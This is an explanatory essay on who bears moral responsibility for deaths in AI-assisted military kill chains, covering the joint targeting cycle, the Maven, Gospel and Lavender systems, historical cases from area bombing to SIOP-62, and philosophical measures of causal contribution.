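# The morally decisive decision in an AI-assisted kill chain

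## How does an AI-assisted strike move from plan to explosion?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a possible target, strikes it and assesses the result. In a large air campaign, most of the work is done at desks before the strike. Analysts assemble files on buildings, equipment and people, planners and lawyers review them, a commander approves a list, and an air crew or missile battery receives an order with target coordinates. Over roughly the last decade, armed forces have brought artificial intelligence into this desk work. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally decides. US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war in Iran, and Israeli forces have used others in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

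Moral thinking about killing in war often starts from a single soldier who picks out an enemy, judges him a fair target and kills him. An AI-assisted strike divides those acts among people who may never meet, some of whom finish their part long before the explosion. Finding out who decided on a death therefore requires knowing what each person does and what each could have stopped.

### The targeting cycle

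Armed forces publish the outline of the procedure. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describe a "joint targeting cycle" of six phases, "joint" because several armed services take part. A newer edition has replaced the American manual, but US officers still learn the same cycle, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). The phases can overlap, and American commanders may depart from the manual when they judge the circumstances exceptional.

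Political leaders and senior commanders open the cycle by setting objectives. In the United States, guidance from the president and the secretary of defense shapes the instructions of the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents every member state, approves the target sets (groups of connected things with a shared function), and the commander works within them. The commander's targeting guidance also sets out who may validate targets and who may approve which strikes. A commander can delegate approval, depending partly on how much incidental harm a strike is likely to do to civilians. This phase determines which kinds of building can be considered as targets later, though nobody has to name a particular building yet.

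Target development turns those categories into names and coordinates. Intelligence analysts break a system into its parts. In one American example, they divide an enemy's air defences into components such as radars, missile sites and airfields, then divide an airfield into runways, fuel, munitions, maintenance areas and personnel. For each candidate target, they record its identification, location, function, description and significance. Function matters as much as location because a bomb can land exactly on the recorded coordinates and still hit the wrong thing if the analysts misjudged the building's use or missed that it had changed.

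Before a candidate becomes a validated target, intelligence staff test the accuracy of the evidence in its file. The US military calls this vetting. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations but has its own "quality control" step. Operations staff then lead validation, asking whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement permit an attack on it, and whether the sources are credible. In NATO, a Target Validation Board makes this judgment. The joint commander or a delegate chairs the board, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on when or how to attack it. Places that law or policy protects go on a no-strike list.

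The allies disagree about what to do when it is unclear whether an object is a military target. NATO presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation to that presumption, arguing that it does not exist in customary international law. Whether weak evidence is enough to approve a target could therefore depend on which headquarters reviews it.

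In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers match each target with a weapon that would do the intended damage, and analysts estimate the harm to civilians nearby. They can lower the estimate by changing the weapon, the method or the time of attack. NATO, which borrows the American method for these estimates, treats the result as an aid to the commander's judgment, not a substitute for it. Even when the expected harm falls within an approved level, the commander must decide for each target whether it would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage.

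In American practice, a team in the air operations center usually compiles a ranked draft of the target list. A coordination board then reviews the draft, and the commander gives final approval. NATO defines the resulting joint prioritized target list as a formal order to engage, so one signature can cover many strikes. The commander can still cancel any of them, and sensitive targets also need the agreement of higher headquarters or a member government. Legal advisers, who should be involved from the beginning, review targets and may ask for more intelligence, but they have no command authority, and the commander is responsible for targeting.

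Component commands, such as the air component, carry out the plan by turning the target list into tasking orders. Units then plan their missions, and someone releases the weapon. NATO expects these people to apply the law themselves, both to the facts they have and to those they should reasonably have obtained. It wants an attack cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But a pilot or missile crew may see little that would reveal either problem. Afterwards, in the sixth phase, intelligence and operations staff assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend hitting the target again or taking it off the list. Their recommendations inform the next round of targeting.

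In practice, existing target lists also shape plans, though the manuals present targets as following from objectives. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, as summarized by Defense One (2026), describes a process that starts when a commander asks for options. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with the no-strike lists, and the plans directorate later converts that database into a war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise describe regional commands that maintain target databases for their standing plans. Analysts may therefore have recorded some of a campaign's targets before anyone decided on the campaign, and its planners choose from those records.

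### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The full cycle suits deliberate targets, which staff know about and prepare for in advance. Some are scheduled for a fixed time, while others are on call, meaning the attack is planned but its timing is left open. Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. These are either known targets that nobody had scheduled or targets that nobody expected to find. The American manual's examples of the most urgent cases include a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction and a wanted leader whose location has just been discovered.

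For dynamic targets, officers use a shorter sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which is often what they mean by a kill chain. Staff detect something that may be a target, establish where and what it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and obtain approval, attack, and check the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to dynamic targets as to deliberate ones, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack. NATO acknowledges that commanders may have to accept more risk when a target is time-sensitive.

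So the two routes distribute the choosing differently. A deliberate target has been before a board and a commander by the time the crew takes off. With an unexpected one, a few people in an operations center may have to identify, validate and approve in quick succession, using authority that somebody delegated to them when the campaign began. (Close combat and self-defence lie outside both procedures.)

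### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software that helps with these steps does not make the weapon autonomous. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under this definition, a munition that circles over an area, picks out a vehicle by its shape and dives on it would be autonomous. If the same recognition software only marked the vehicle on a screen and an officer had to order the attack, the weapon would not be autonomous.

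The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is formal, so a system counts as decision support whether the officer studies its recommendation for an hour or accepts it at a glance. Campaigns against "killer robots" have mainly targeted autonomous weapons. Maven and the two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, count as decision support because a human gives approval, and the dispute is over how much that approval means.

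### Maven, the Gospel and Lavender

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project's main software is the Maven Smart System. Its existence and general workings are officially confirmed. Pentagon officials have demonstrated it in public, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that it would become a program of record, with its own place in the budget. NATO also has a version, which reached full operational capability in June 2026 (Janes, 2026). Much of the finer detail about the system comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS that relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project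 Maven*.

Aalok Mehta, who directs the institute's AI center, told Al-Monitor (2026) that Maven is "essentially an overlay". It sits on top of feeds that used to arrive separately: drone video, satellite and radar imagery, signals intelligence, documents, and the locations of friendly troops. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, comparing factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen.

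Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a more recent addition that lets staff question the system in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that they can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. CSIS identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. The evidence that it was used through Maven in the Iran war comes from press reports.

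Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from identifying a target to acting on it used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The best-known measure of the labor saved comes from exercises that a US Army corps held in 2023 and 2024. The corps showed that about 20 people using Maven could match the Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff.

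The comparison comes from an exercise, not a war, and it measured overall performance rather than mistakes. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor, but offers no figures on wrong identifications. It is also hard to tell how much judgment is lost with a smaller staff. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, most of the work saved is clerical. But a person who moves a detection from one system to another also looks at it, and may occasionally object.

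On its website in November 2023, Israel's military described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) as a system that extracts intelligence automatically to produce targets at a fast pace, then passes a recommendation to a human analyst. The recommendations concern buildings and equipment. The military has not published a list of the system's inputs, but people familiar with such systems have told journalists that they typically use drone footage, intercepted communications and records of movement.

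Lavender assesses people, and the official and reported accounts of it conflict. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scored nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members, and from this it derived identifying features, such as sharing a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. People above a chosen score became candidates for attack. The officers also described a known error rate and preset allowances for civilian deaths.

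The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts there is a person between the software's output and the strike, but the accounts differ on whether the software classified people as militants or only collected what analysts already had on them.

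### The four stages

The phases of the cycle fall into four stages when the question is who decides. Post-strike assessment comes after the deaths in question, though it can put a target back on the list.

| Stage | What happens there | Who decides | Work that software now does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign design | Leaders set the aims, target categories, pace and limits before anyone chooses particular targets | Governments, the joint commander, planners | Suggests courses of action (Maven) |
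| Target development | Staff identify a person or object, classify it as military and put it on a list | Analysts, reviewers, the validation board | Searches data and marks objects (Maven); recommends buildings and equipment (Gospel); scores persons (Lavender, as reported; the military denies it) |
| Authorization | Someone with authority to order a particular strike approves it, on the advice of weaponeers and lawyers | The commander or a delegate | Ranks the available means of attack and presents options (Maven) |
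| Engagement | A crew or operator releases or launches the weapon | The crew or operator, under orders | Carries the order and displays the effects (Maven) |

Software does the most in target development, where there was the most data and too few people to review it. Its role in campaign design appears small on the public evidence, since none of the uses CSIS describes amounts to choosing a war's aims or the categories of target. A human officer still authorizes each strike, but may be choosing from a list that an algorithm has ranked. Maven also blurs the boundaries between the stages. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a single user goes from a yellow box to a strike order, while in Joshi's account that process involves an intelligence directorate, a weaponeer, a lawyer and two further staffs. The demonstrations cannot show whether units at war let one person carry out the whole process.

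Suppose an AI-assisted strike kills a man in his house. A government chose to go to war, and a commander chose the kinds of target that would further its aims. Someone set the criteria that led a program to flag him. An analyst passed the flag on, a lawyer raised no objection, an officer with authority approved the strike, and a crew released a bomb on a set of coordinates. Several of these people could have prevented his death, and some never knew he existed. Which of them, if any, decided that he would die?

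## Who decided who died in strategic bombing and nuclear targeting?

Armed forces divided the work of killing among planners, analysts and crews long before they had software, and bombing campaigns left unusually full records of this. In the bombing of Germany, the atomic attacks on Japan and the first American plan for nuclear war, one group of people chose the category of victims and another chose the places to attack, and only some of them could have refused.

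### Bomber Command and area bombing

On 14 February 1942 the British Air Ministry gave RAF Bomber Command, the country's heavy bomber force, a new directive. *Area bombing*, a documentary history, quotes the directive's central instruction, which was to focus operations on "the morale of the enemy civil population", and on industrial workers in particular. According to World War Two Daily's *February 14, 1942* (2019), a clarification the next day specified that crews were to aim at built-up areas. Area bombing therefore meant attacking a whole city district, regardless of which factories stood in it.

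Part of the reason was that cities were the only targets average crews could reliably find at night. Before the war, the British government would have considered such an instruction illegal, though the modern law of precautions in attack was still decades away. The Air Ministry, with the government's backing, had already chosen the category of victims and issued the directive when Sir Arthur Harris, whose name became attached to the policy, took over Bomber Command.

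Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), supplied a supporting calculation. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* dates his paper to 30 March 1942, six weeks after the directive, and credits it with strengthening Churchill's resolve. Lindemann used the results of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns to estimate how many people bombing would make homeless, but not how many it would kill. He wrote that one ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and put 100 to 200 people out of their homes. He expected each bomber to make nearly 14 operational flights, which works out at roughly 1,400 to 2,800 people made homeless over its working life for every ton it could carry.

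The surviving replies are about whether the numbers were right. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, told Churchill that the calculations were "simple, clear and convincing" but depended on bomber production, according to the catalogue entry for his minute of 6 April 1942. The scientist Henry Tizard doubted that the policy could be decisive before mid-1943, according to the entry for his minute of 20 April 1942. Neither entry mentions an objection to making householders the target. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (2017) argues that the misuse of operational research, the scientific study of military operations, helped validate the campaign.

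Harris decided every day whether the bombers would fly and which targets they would attack that night, writes the physicist Freeman Dyson (2006) in *A Failure of Intelligence*. Dyson had joined Bomber Command's Operational Research Section in July 1943. In later precision attacks, a "master bomber" flew low over the target, marked it with flares and told the heavy bombers by radio where to aim. The airman who released a bomb therefore sometimes had not chosen where to aim it.

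The death toll of a raid is a poor measure of what its planners decided, because nobody fully controlled how many people died. Dyson reports that Bomber Command tried to start a firestorm in every city it attacked but succeeded only in Hamburg in July 1943, where about 40,000 people died, and in Dresden in February 1945. A typical major raid killed a few thousand. He thought a firestorm probably needed a concentration of old buildings, a dense fall of incendiaries and unstable air. Harris sent the bombers to Berlin sixteen times between November 1943 and March 1944 to start a firestorm, and none of the raids did.

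Dyson's section existed to give senior officers independent advice, but its head, Basil Dickins, was in a weak position to refuse Harris because he was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing him. Unlike Patrick Blackett, the navy's scientific adviser, who had a university post to return to, Dickins could not threaten to resign, and he never seriously questioned Harris's strategy. Dyson mostly studied bomber losses. He estimated, for example, that collisions had destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 flights. Such work was meant to save airmen, but it also helped to keep the bombing going.

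Crews could make some decisions about their own survival. They switched off a warning radar that raised too many false alarms, and they strayed from the formation because they feared collisions. They had much less say over the target, and their commanders misled them about it. In extracts from his memoir *Disturbing the Universe*, Dyson (1979) recalls that crews heard they were winning the battle of Berlin when he knew they were losing it. They were especially happy to destroy Würzburg because German radars carried its name, and nobody told them that the city had nothing to do with the radars. A crew that refused to fly on the Dresden raid would have removed one aircraft from a force of nearly 800, a fact the philosopher Christopher Kutz later used in an argument about complicity.

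Dyson's best-known claim is that technology had made evil anonymous, "organized bureaucratically so that no individual is responsible for what happens". He writes that the bomb aimer with a smudge on his radar screen, the operations officer with his papers and Dyson himself with his probabilities did not feel personally responsible. That describes how they felt, but the rest of his account identifies people who decided. He writes that Harris was willing to take responsibility for what he did and was carrying out a policy set by the government. Dyson places the root of the evil further back, in the doctrine of strategic bombing that had guided the force since 1936.

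The memoir is also one man's recollection after more than thirty years, and his two accounts differ on how people felt. In 1979 he wrote that none of them particularly cared about the people they killed, but in 2006 he recalled that some in the section were sickened by Harris's ferocity after Dresden.

### The Target Committee and Kyoto

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, set up a Target Committee of scientists and air force officers on 27 April 1945. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, was in charge of the committee. At the first meeting, members considered sixteen areas of Japan, according to *Target Committee Recommendations*, the museum page that carries Derry and Ramsey (1945). They met again on 10 and 11 May, holding the final session in the office of Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The agenda in Atomic Archive's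 *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* included the height of detonation, the release of the "gadget" (the bomb), and "psychological factors" in choosing a target.

Joyce Stearns, a scientist representing the air force, presented a shortlist in order of preference: Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and Kokura. According to the minutes quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015), each target had to be a large urban area more than three miles across that the blast could damage effectively and that was likely to remain unattacked until August. The members passed over Tokyo because it was already rubble, so a city qualified partly because earlier raids had spared it. They wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough for the world to recognize the weapon's importance, as the Nuclear Museum recounts.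 By late May their list was Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto.

The committee chose among cities, but the idea of attacking a city was older. The historian Sean Malloy writes in *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* that early discussions in Washington had concerned a military target. He traces the assumption that the bomb would be used on a city to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, where it apparently arose largely from technical concerns about delivering the bomb and making it work. If he is right, people solving an engineering problem did much to choose the category of victims, perhaps without seeing it as a choice about victims.

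Senior officials later endorsed the choice. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy, recommended using the bomb without warning on a "dual target". Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945) defines this as a military installation or war plant surrounded by or next to homes and other vulnerable buildings. Officials could therefore call the target military while counting on the bomb to destroy the houses around it.

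Stimson then removed Kyoto, Japan's most cherished cultural center, from the target list, and Nagasaki replaced it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Kyoto had about a million inhabitants and had been first on the May shortlist. An official in Washington who would not fly on the raid had changed which people were in danger, though his veto did not reduce the number of cities at risk.

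The people of Nagasaki died partly because Stimson had struck Kyoto off the target list and other officials had added their city. The bomber's primary target on 9 August 1945 was Kokura, but haze and smoke hid the aiming point, so the crew followed its instructions for bad visibility and flew on to Nagasaki, the secondary target.

Dyson doubts that anyone was likely to refuse to use the bomb by that stage. The bombers, bases and trained crews were in place, and American fire raids had already killed people on a similar scale in Tokyo. Anyone who called the atomic attack simply wrong would have had to condemn those raids as well. In his view, governments had prejudged the moral question years earlier, when they built bomber forces to use against civilians. This momentum may explain why Stimson did not stop the bombing of cities, but it did not prevent him from rejecting Kyoto, the committee's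 first choice, once he had a reason he was prepared to act on.

### SIOP-62 and the arithmetic of aim points

By the late 1950s several American commands were planning their own nuclear strikes, often on the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined their plans. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for the 1962 fiscal year and took effect in April 1961. Nobody carried it out, so there is evidence of how planners chose but not of how crews would have behaved.

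President Dwight Eisenhower approved the categories of targets. A staff study had compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both. It favored the mix, and Eisenhower accepted this in February 1960, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing that President John F. Kennedy received. William Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004) reports that Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted that prevailing in such a war, as the study defined it, would require killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

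The Joint Chiefs then set the levels of damage. Burr, who had to infer some of the figures from censored documents, puts them at a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and a 90 percent probability of destroying half the industrial floor space at urban and industrial targets.

A joint staff in Nebraska chose the targets. Its director, General Thomas Power, also commanded the Strategic Air Command, which operated the air force's long-range bombers and missiles. The staff narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets in a catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia to 3,729 installations. Because one explosion could destroy several neighboring sites, analysts grouped them into "target islands" and chose an aim point for each. Kennedy's briefing gives the total as 1,060 aim points, while the official history summarized in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007)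 gives 1,043.

Next, planners assigned weapons to each aim point until the chance of success reached the required level. In a simple model, every weapon has the same chance of failing and failures are independent, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances. A requirement of 90 percent success allows a one-in-ten chance that every weapon fails. A requirement of 99 percent allows one in a hundred, which is one-tenth of one-tenth, and so takes twice as many weapons. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara the same ratio in February 1961. He added that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, which also fits the model closely.

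The full plan assigned 3,267 weapons. McNamara asked how many the staff would use on a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and the answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of 22 kilotons.

The supply of weapons also shaped the plan. The planners gave a target to every weapon system due to enter service during the plan's lifetime, so a new missile would have a target whether or not anyone had first identified a military need for another strike. The army's chief of staff, George Decker, complained that the plan reflected the forces available and wanted it to start from more precise objectives.

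The damage calculations left out many of the expected deaths because they counted blast but ignored fire and radiation. They also treated a weapon that missed as having done nothing, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, pointed out that misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". The Joint Chiefs nevertheless knew the likely scale. In June 1961 they estimated that the full attack would kill some 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). They also could not blame a machine for the aim points. The Strategic Air Command had won the planning job partly by advertising its computers, but a navy investigation found that staff did more than 95 percent of the targeting work by hand.

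Several senior officials objected to the plan, but it went into effect anyway. Burke and Kistiakowsky said it would cause excessive destruction. Eisenhower told an aide that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had already approved its basis and was about to leave office. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the United States could leave China out if it was not fighting. According to an account that the journalist Fred Kaplan assembled from interviews, Power replied that this would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan to kill millions of Chinese people when it was not their war was not a good plan.

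The president had final authority over the attack. He could refuse to authorize it or, on paper, refuse parts of it, but other people had made those parts hard to separate. Kennedy's briefing said that he could order that no cities be struck directly. It also said that carrying out only part of the plan posed "grave risks", and that there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly once he had given the order. Even if he spared the cities, casualties would still run to many millions, according to the briefing. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many of those were close to cities.

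The planning papers only partly show what crews knew. The staff prepared a "strike timing sheet" for each bomber or missile that set how and when it would reach its target without destroying other American forces on the way. Special secrecy rules restricted the plan to people who needed to know. A crew could therefore prepare its own mission in detail without learning why the planners had chosen its aim point or how many other weapons they had assigned to it.

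### The term "desk killer"

A "desk killer", or "desk murderer", is someone who kills through paperwork. The term corresponds to the German *Schreibtischtäter*, literally "desk perpetrator", and comes from the prosecution of Nazi administrators. Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, the prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, described him as a new kind of killer who worked from behind a desk. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial, and her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) made him the standard example of an administrator of mass murder. The judges held that in crimes on this scale, responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who holds the weapon. They were referring to the higher levels of command, where people give the orders.

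One objection to calling military planners desk killers is that they share Eichmann's working method but not his crime. Eichmann helped to run a program whose purpose was to destroy a people, so its victims could not save themselves by surrendering. A military planner normally wants to defeat an enemy, may lawfully target enemy forces, and has no reason to continue once the enemy gives up.

The objection is strongest for a planner who selects an airfield and tries to limit the deaths around it. It is weaker for the directive of February 1942, which made civilian morale the object of attack, and for a plan that would have killed millions of Chinese people whose government might not have been at war. Even those planners wanted victory or deterrence, not the extermination of a people. That difference affects what they were guilty of, if anything, but the decisions were still theirs. Lindemann's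 paper and the SIOP damage levels may deserve a very different judgment from Eichmann's deportation orders, but the judges' point about distance applies to them too, because a person can bear heavy responsibility for a death without going near the weapon.

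## What would make one decision the decisive one?

Stimson's veto over Kyoto affected who died, although other people chose to attack cities and released the bombs. "Deciding who dies" can therefore refer to several acts, and different people in one kill chain can perform them.

### Four meanings of "deciding who dies"

The decisive decision could be the one that determines which category of people is at risk. A government that makes bridges or militants' homes a permitted kind of target endangers everyone at or near such places without knowing who they are. The decisive decision could also be the one that singles out a particular person or place, as when an analyst enters an address in a target file. Or it could be the officer's decision to approve the strike, or the crew's decision to release the weapon.

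A planner who orders attacks on militants' homes gets what he wanted whichever homes turn out to fit that description, so his decision could have led to the deaths of entirely different people. The analyst's entry concerns one particular house, and the strike has gone wrong if the bomb falls on another.

Permission is different again, and it has a parallel in biology. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of a protein, triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that the protein merely "permits" the process. An approval resembles such a switch because it is a yes or a no, and the details of what follows come from a file that somebody else wrote. But an officer, unlike a protein, can consider whether to act, and may save everyone in the building by withholding approval.

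These meanings match the four stages only loosely. Campaign design mostly fixes categories, but setting the criteria by which software flags a target also fixes categories, and that happens during target development. Stimson was near the top of the government, but his ruling concerned one named city.

### Would the deaths have happened anyway?

Suppose a war plan covers a region with 100,000 buildings and permits attacks on those the enemy uses for military purposes. Analysts using an AI decision-support system nominate 2,000 buildings. An officer approves 1,900. Planners have enough aircraft for 400 strikes, so they schedule 400, and crews carry them all out. (Approval and scheduling both belong to the authorization stage.) One of the 400 buildings is a house, and the strike kills a family inside. The numbers are invented so that every test can be tried on the same chain.

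Under the simplest test of causation, the but-for test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If nobody else would have done the missing step, the family would have lived had any one of the plan, the nomination, the approval, the scheduling or the release not happened. Each was necessary, so the test cannot single one out.

Naumov and Tao (2025) show in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that this is a general feature of procedures with several vetoes. They study decisions that people make one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. They define a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In most of the thirteen American colonies, the assembly, the governor and the king could each block a bill, so all three were responsible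 for any bill that became law.

They prove that such a procedure avoids shared responsibility only if every path through it gives one person complete power over the result at some point. With two people, one of them must have that power from the start. An armed force that adds another veto to protect civilians also adds another person who could have prevented a death. The proof assumes that everyone knows what happened earlier, but a bomber crew often doesn't.

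The definition has an odd consequence when a house survives. An analyst who leaves a family's house off the list could not have guaranteed a strike by nominating it, since later people might have refused. On this definition, neither the analyst nor anyone else is responsible for the family's survival. But a crew that refuses after everyone else has agreed is responsible for the family's survival, because it could have guaranteed the strike.

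Duplicated work causes a different problem for the but-for test. Suppose two analysts had nominated the house independently, and either nomination would have been enough to put it on the list. The house would still have been on the list if only one of them had nominated it, so the test implies that neither nomination caused the deaths, which is hard to believe.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the fewest other changes that would make the outcome depend on that act. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before the outcome depends on any one vote, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, the outcome already depends on each vote for the winner, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. An act that is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

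In the original chain, every post gets a score of 1 because k is zero throughout. With two analysts, each nomination gets 1/2, because one change (removing the other nomination) would make it critical. The approval, the scheduling and the release still get 1. An armed force could lower its analysts' scores by hiring more analysts to duplicate their work, without making the family any safer.

The score also depends on how we describe a back-up. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if we can legitimately imagine Billy missing, and 1/2 if we can't because his aim is perfect. Similarly, if the second analyst would have nominated the house a day later, two investigators could agree about everything that happened and still give the first analyst different scores, because they disagree about whether it is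 legitimate to imagine the second analyst not nominating it.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, although the second shared the decision with many others. The measure also leaves out intentions and the agent's alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment. It can show that the officer's approval was critical, but not whether the officer did wrong by giving it.

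### How much did each step narrow the field?

The family died because the chain ended at their house rather than at one of the 99,600 buildings that were spared. One way to find the decisive step is to look for the one where most of that selection happened.

Information theory measures selection in bits. A step that cuts the number of candidates to a half contributes one bit, and a step that cuts it to a quarter contributes two. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of candidates before the step to candidates after it. Logarithms are convenient because the bits from successive steps can be added.

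| Step | Buildings before | Buildings after | Share that passes | Narrowing in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nomination | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 5.64 |
| Approval | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Scheduling | 1,900 | 400 | 21% | 2.25 |
| Release | 400 | 400 | 100% | 0 |

Nomination accounts for about 71 percent of the narrowing and approval for about 1 percent. If the decisive decision is the one that did most to pick out this house, it was probably made during target development, even though the approving officer could have stopped the strike.

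But a random filter also narrows the list of possible targets. If a computer had drawn 2,000 addresses by lottery, nomination would still have contributed 5.64 bits, though nobody would have judged the family's house a better target than the one next door. Choosing to use a lottery might be a terrible moral choice, but the draw itself would not be a moral choice. At Kokura in August 1945, haze and smoke helped determine which of two cities the bomb would destroy, which is one bit of selection. A selection becomes a moral choice only if a person makes it, or sets the rule for it, for reasons that person could have weighed differently.

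Low scores can also be misleading. One officer might study all 2,000 files closely, find 100 bad ones and approve the rest, while another might reject 100 at random without opening a file. Both would contribute 0.07 bits. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review of good nominations, so other evidence is needed to show whether the officer exercised judgment.

The result also depends on which set of buildings the count starts from. If the country has a million buildings and the war plan confines attacks to one region with 100,000, campaign design contributes another 3.32 bits. If an older database had already marked 3,000 buildings as suspicious and the analysts chose only from those, nomination would contribute 0.58 bits and compiling the database would contribute the other 5.06. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues found a similar limit in *Measuring causal specificity*.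 Their information-theoretic measure of how specific a cause is to its effect is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. The table is based on the assumption that all 100,000 buildings began as equally likely targets, which is rarely true in a war.

### Do causal contributions come in degrees?

Some philosophers of war want to claim that a munitions worker contributes too little to an unjust war to be liable to attack, that is, to have forfeited her right against it. This requires a way to compare contributions. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) argue that contributing comes in degrees, but causing does not. For example, it makes no sense to say that either Terry Pratchett or Neil Gaiman authored their novel *Good Omens* "more" than the other, though one may have supplied more of the ideas.

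They measure a cause's contribution by how close it came to being sufficient. For each cause, they take the probability of the effect given that cause and the background circumstances, then divide it by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. In their example, a very drunk driver crashes in mild rain. If the chance of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

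On this view, an early act does not contribute less just because many events follow it. Someone who lights a slow fuse contributes a great deal to an explosion days later, because the explosion was likely from the moment the fuse was lit. If the fuse goes out at once and lightning sets off the bomb, lighting the fuse contributed little. Influence on other people also counts. A cabinet member whose vote makes her colleagues more likely to vote for war contributes more than they do. By the same reasoning, a software recommendation contributes more if it makes reviewers more likely to agree with it.

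The formula is awkward to apply to a kill chain, however, because each step presupposes the one before, whereas drink and rain are separate conditions that combine. A nominated building has a 20 percent chance of a strike, an approved one 21 percent and a scheduled one 100 percent. If we leave out the plan and the release, the formula gives nomination 14 percent of the contribution, approval 15 percent and scheduling 71 percent, which nearly reverses the order from the narrowing test. Scheduling gets the largest share because nobody schedules a building until others have nominated and approved it, so its probability already reflects those decisions.

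Beebee and Kaiserman themselves doubt that degrees of contribution will sort people neatly. Tightening a screw on a tank may contribute almost nothing if dozens of workers could have done it, but a lot if only one specialist could have done it and he noticed the loose screw by chance. Beebee and Kaiserman take no position on whether the size of a contribution affects liability at all.

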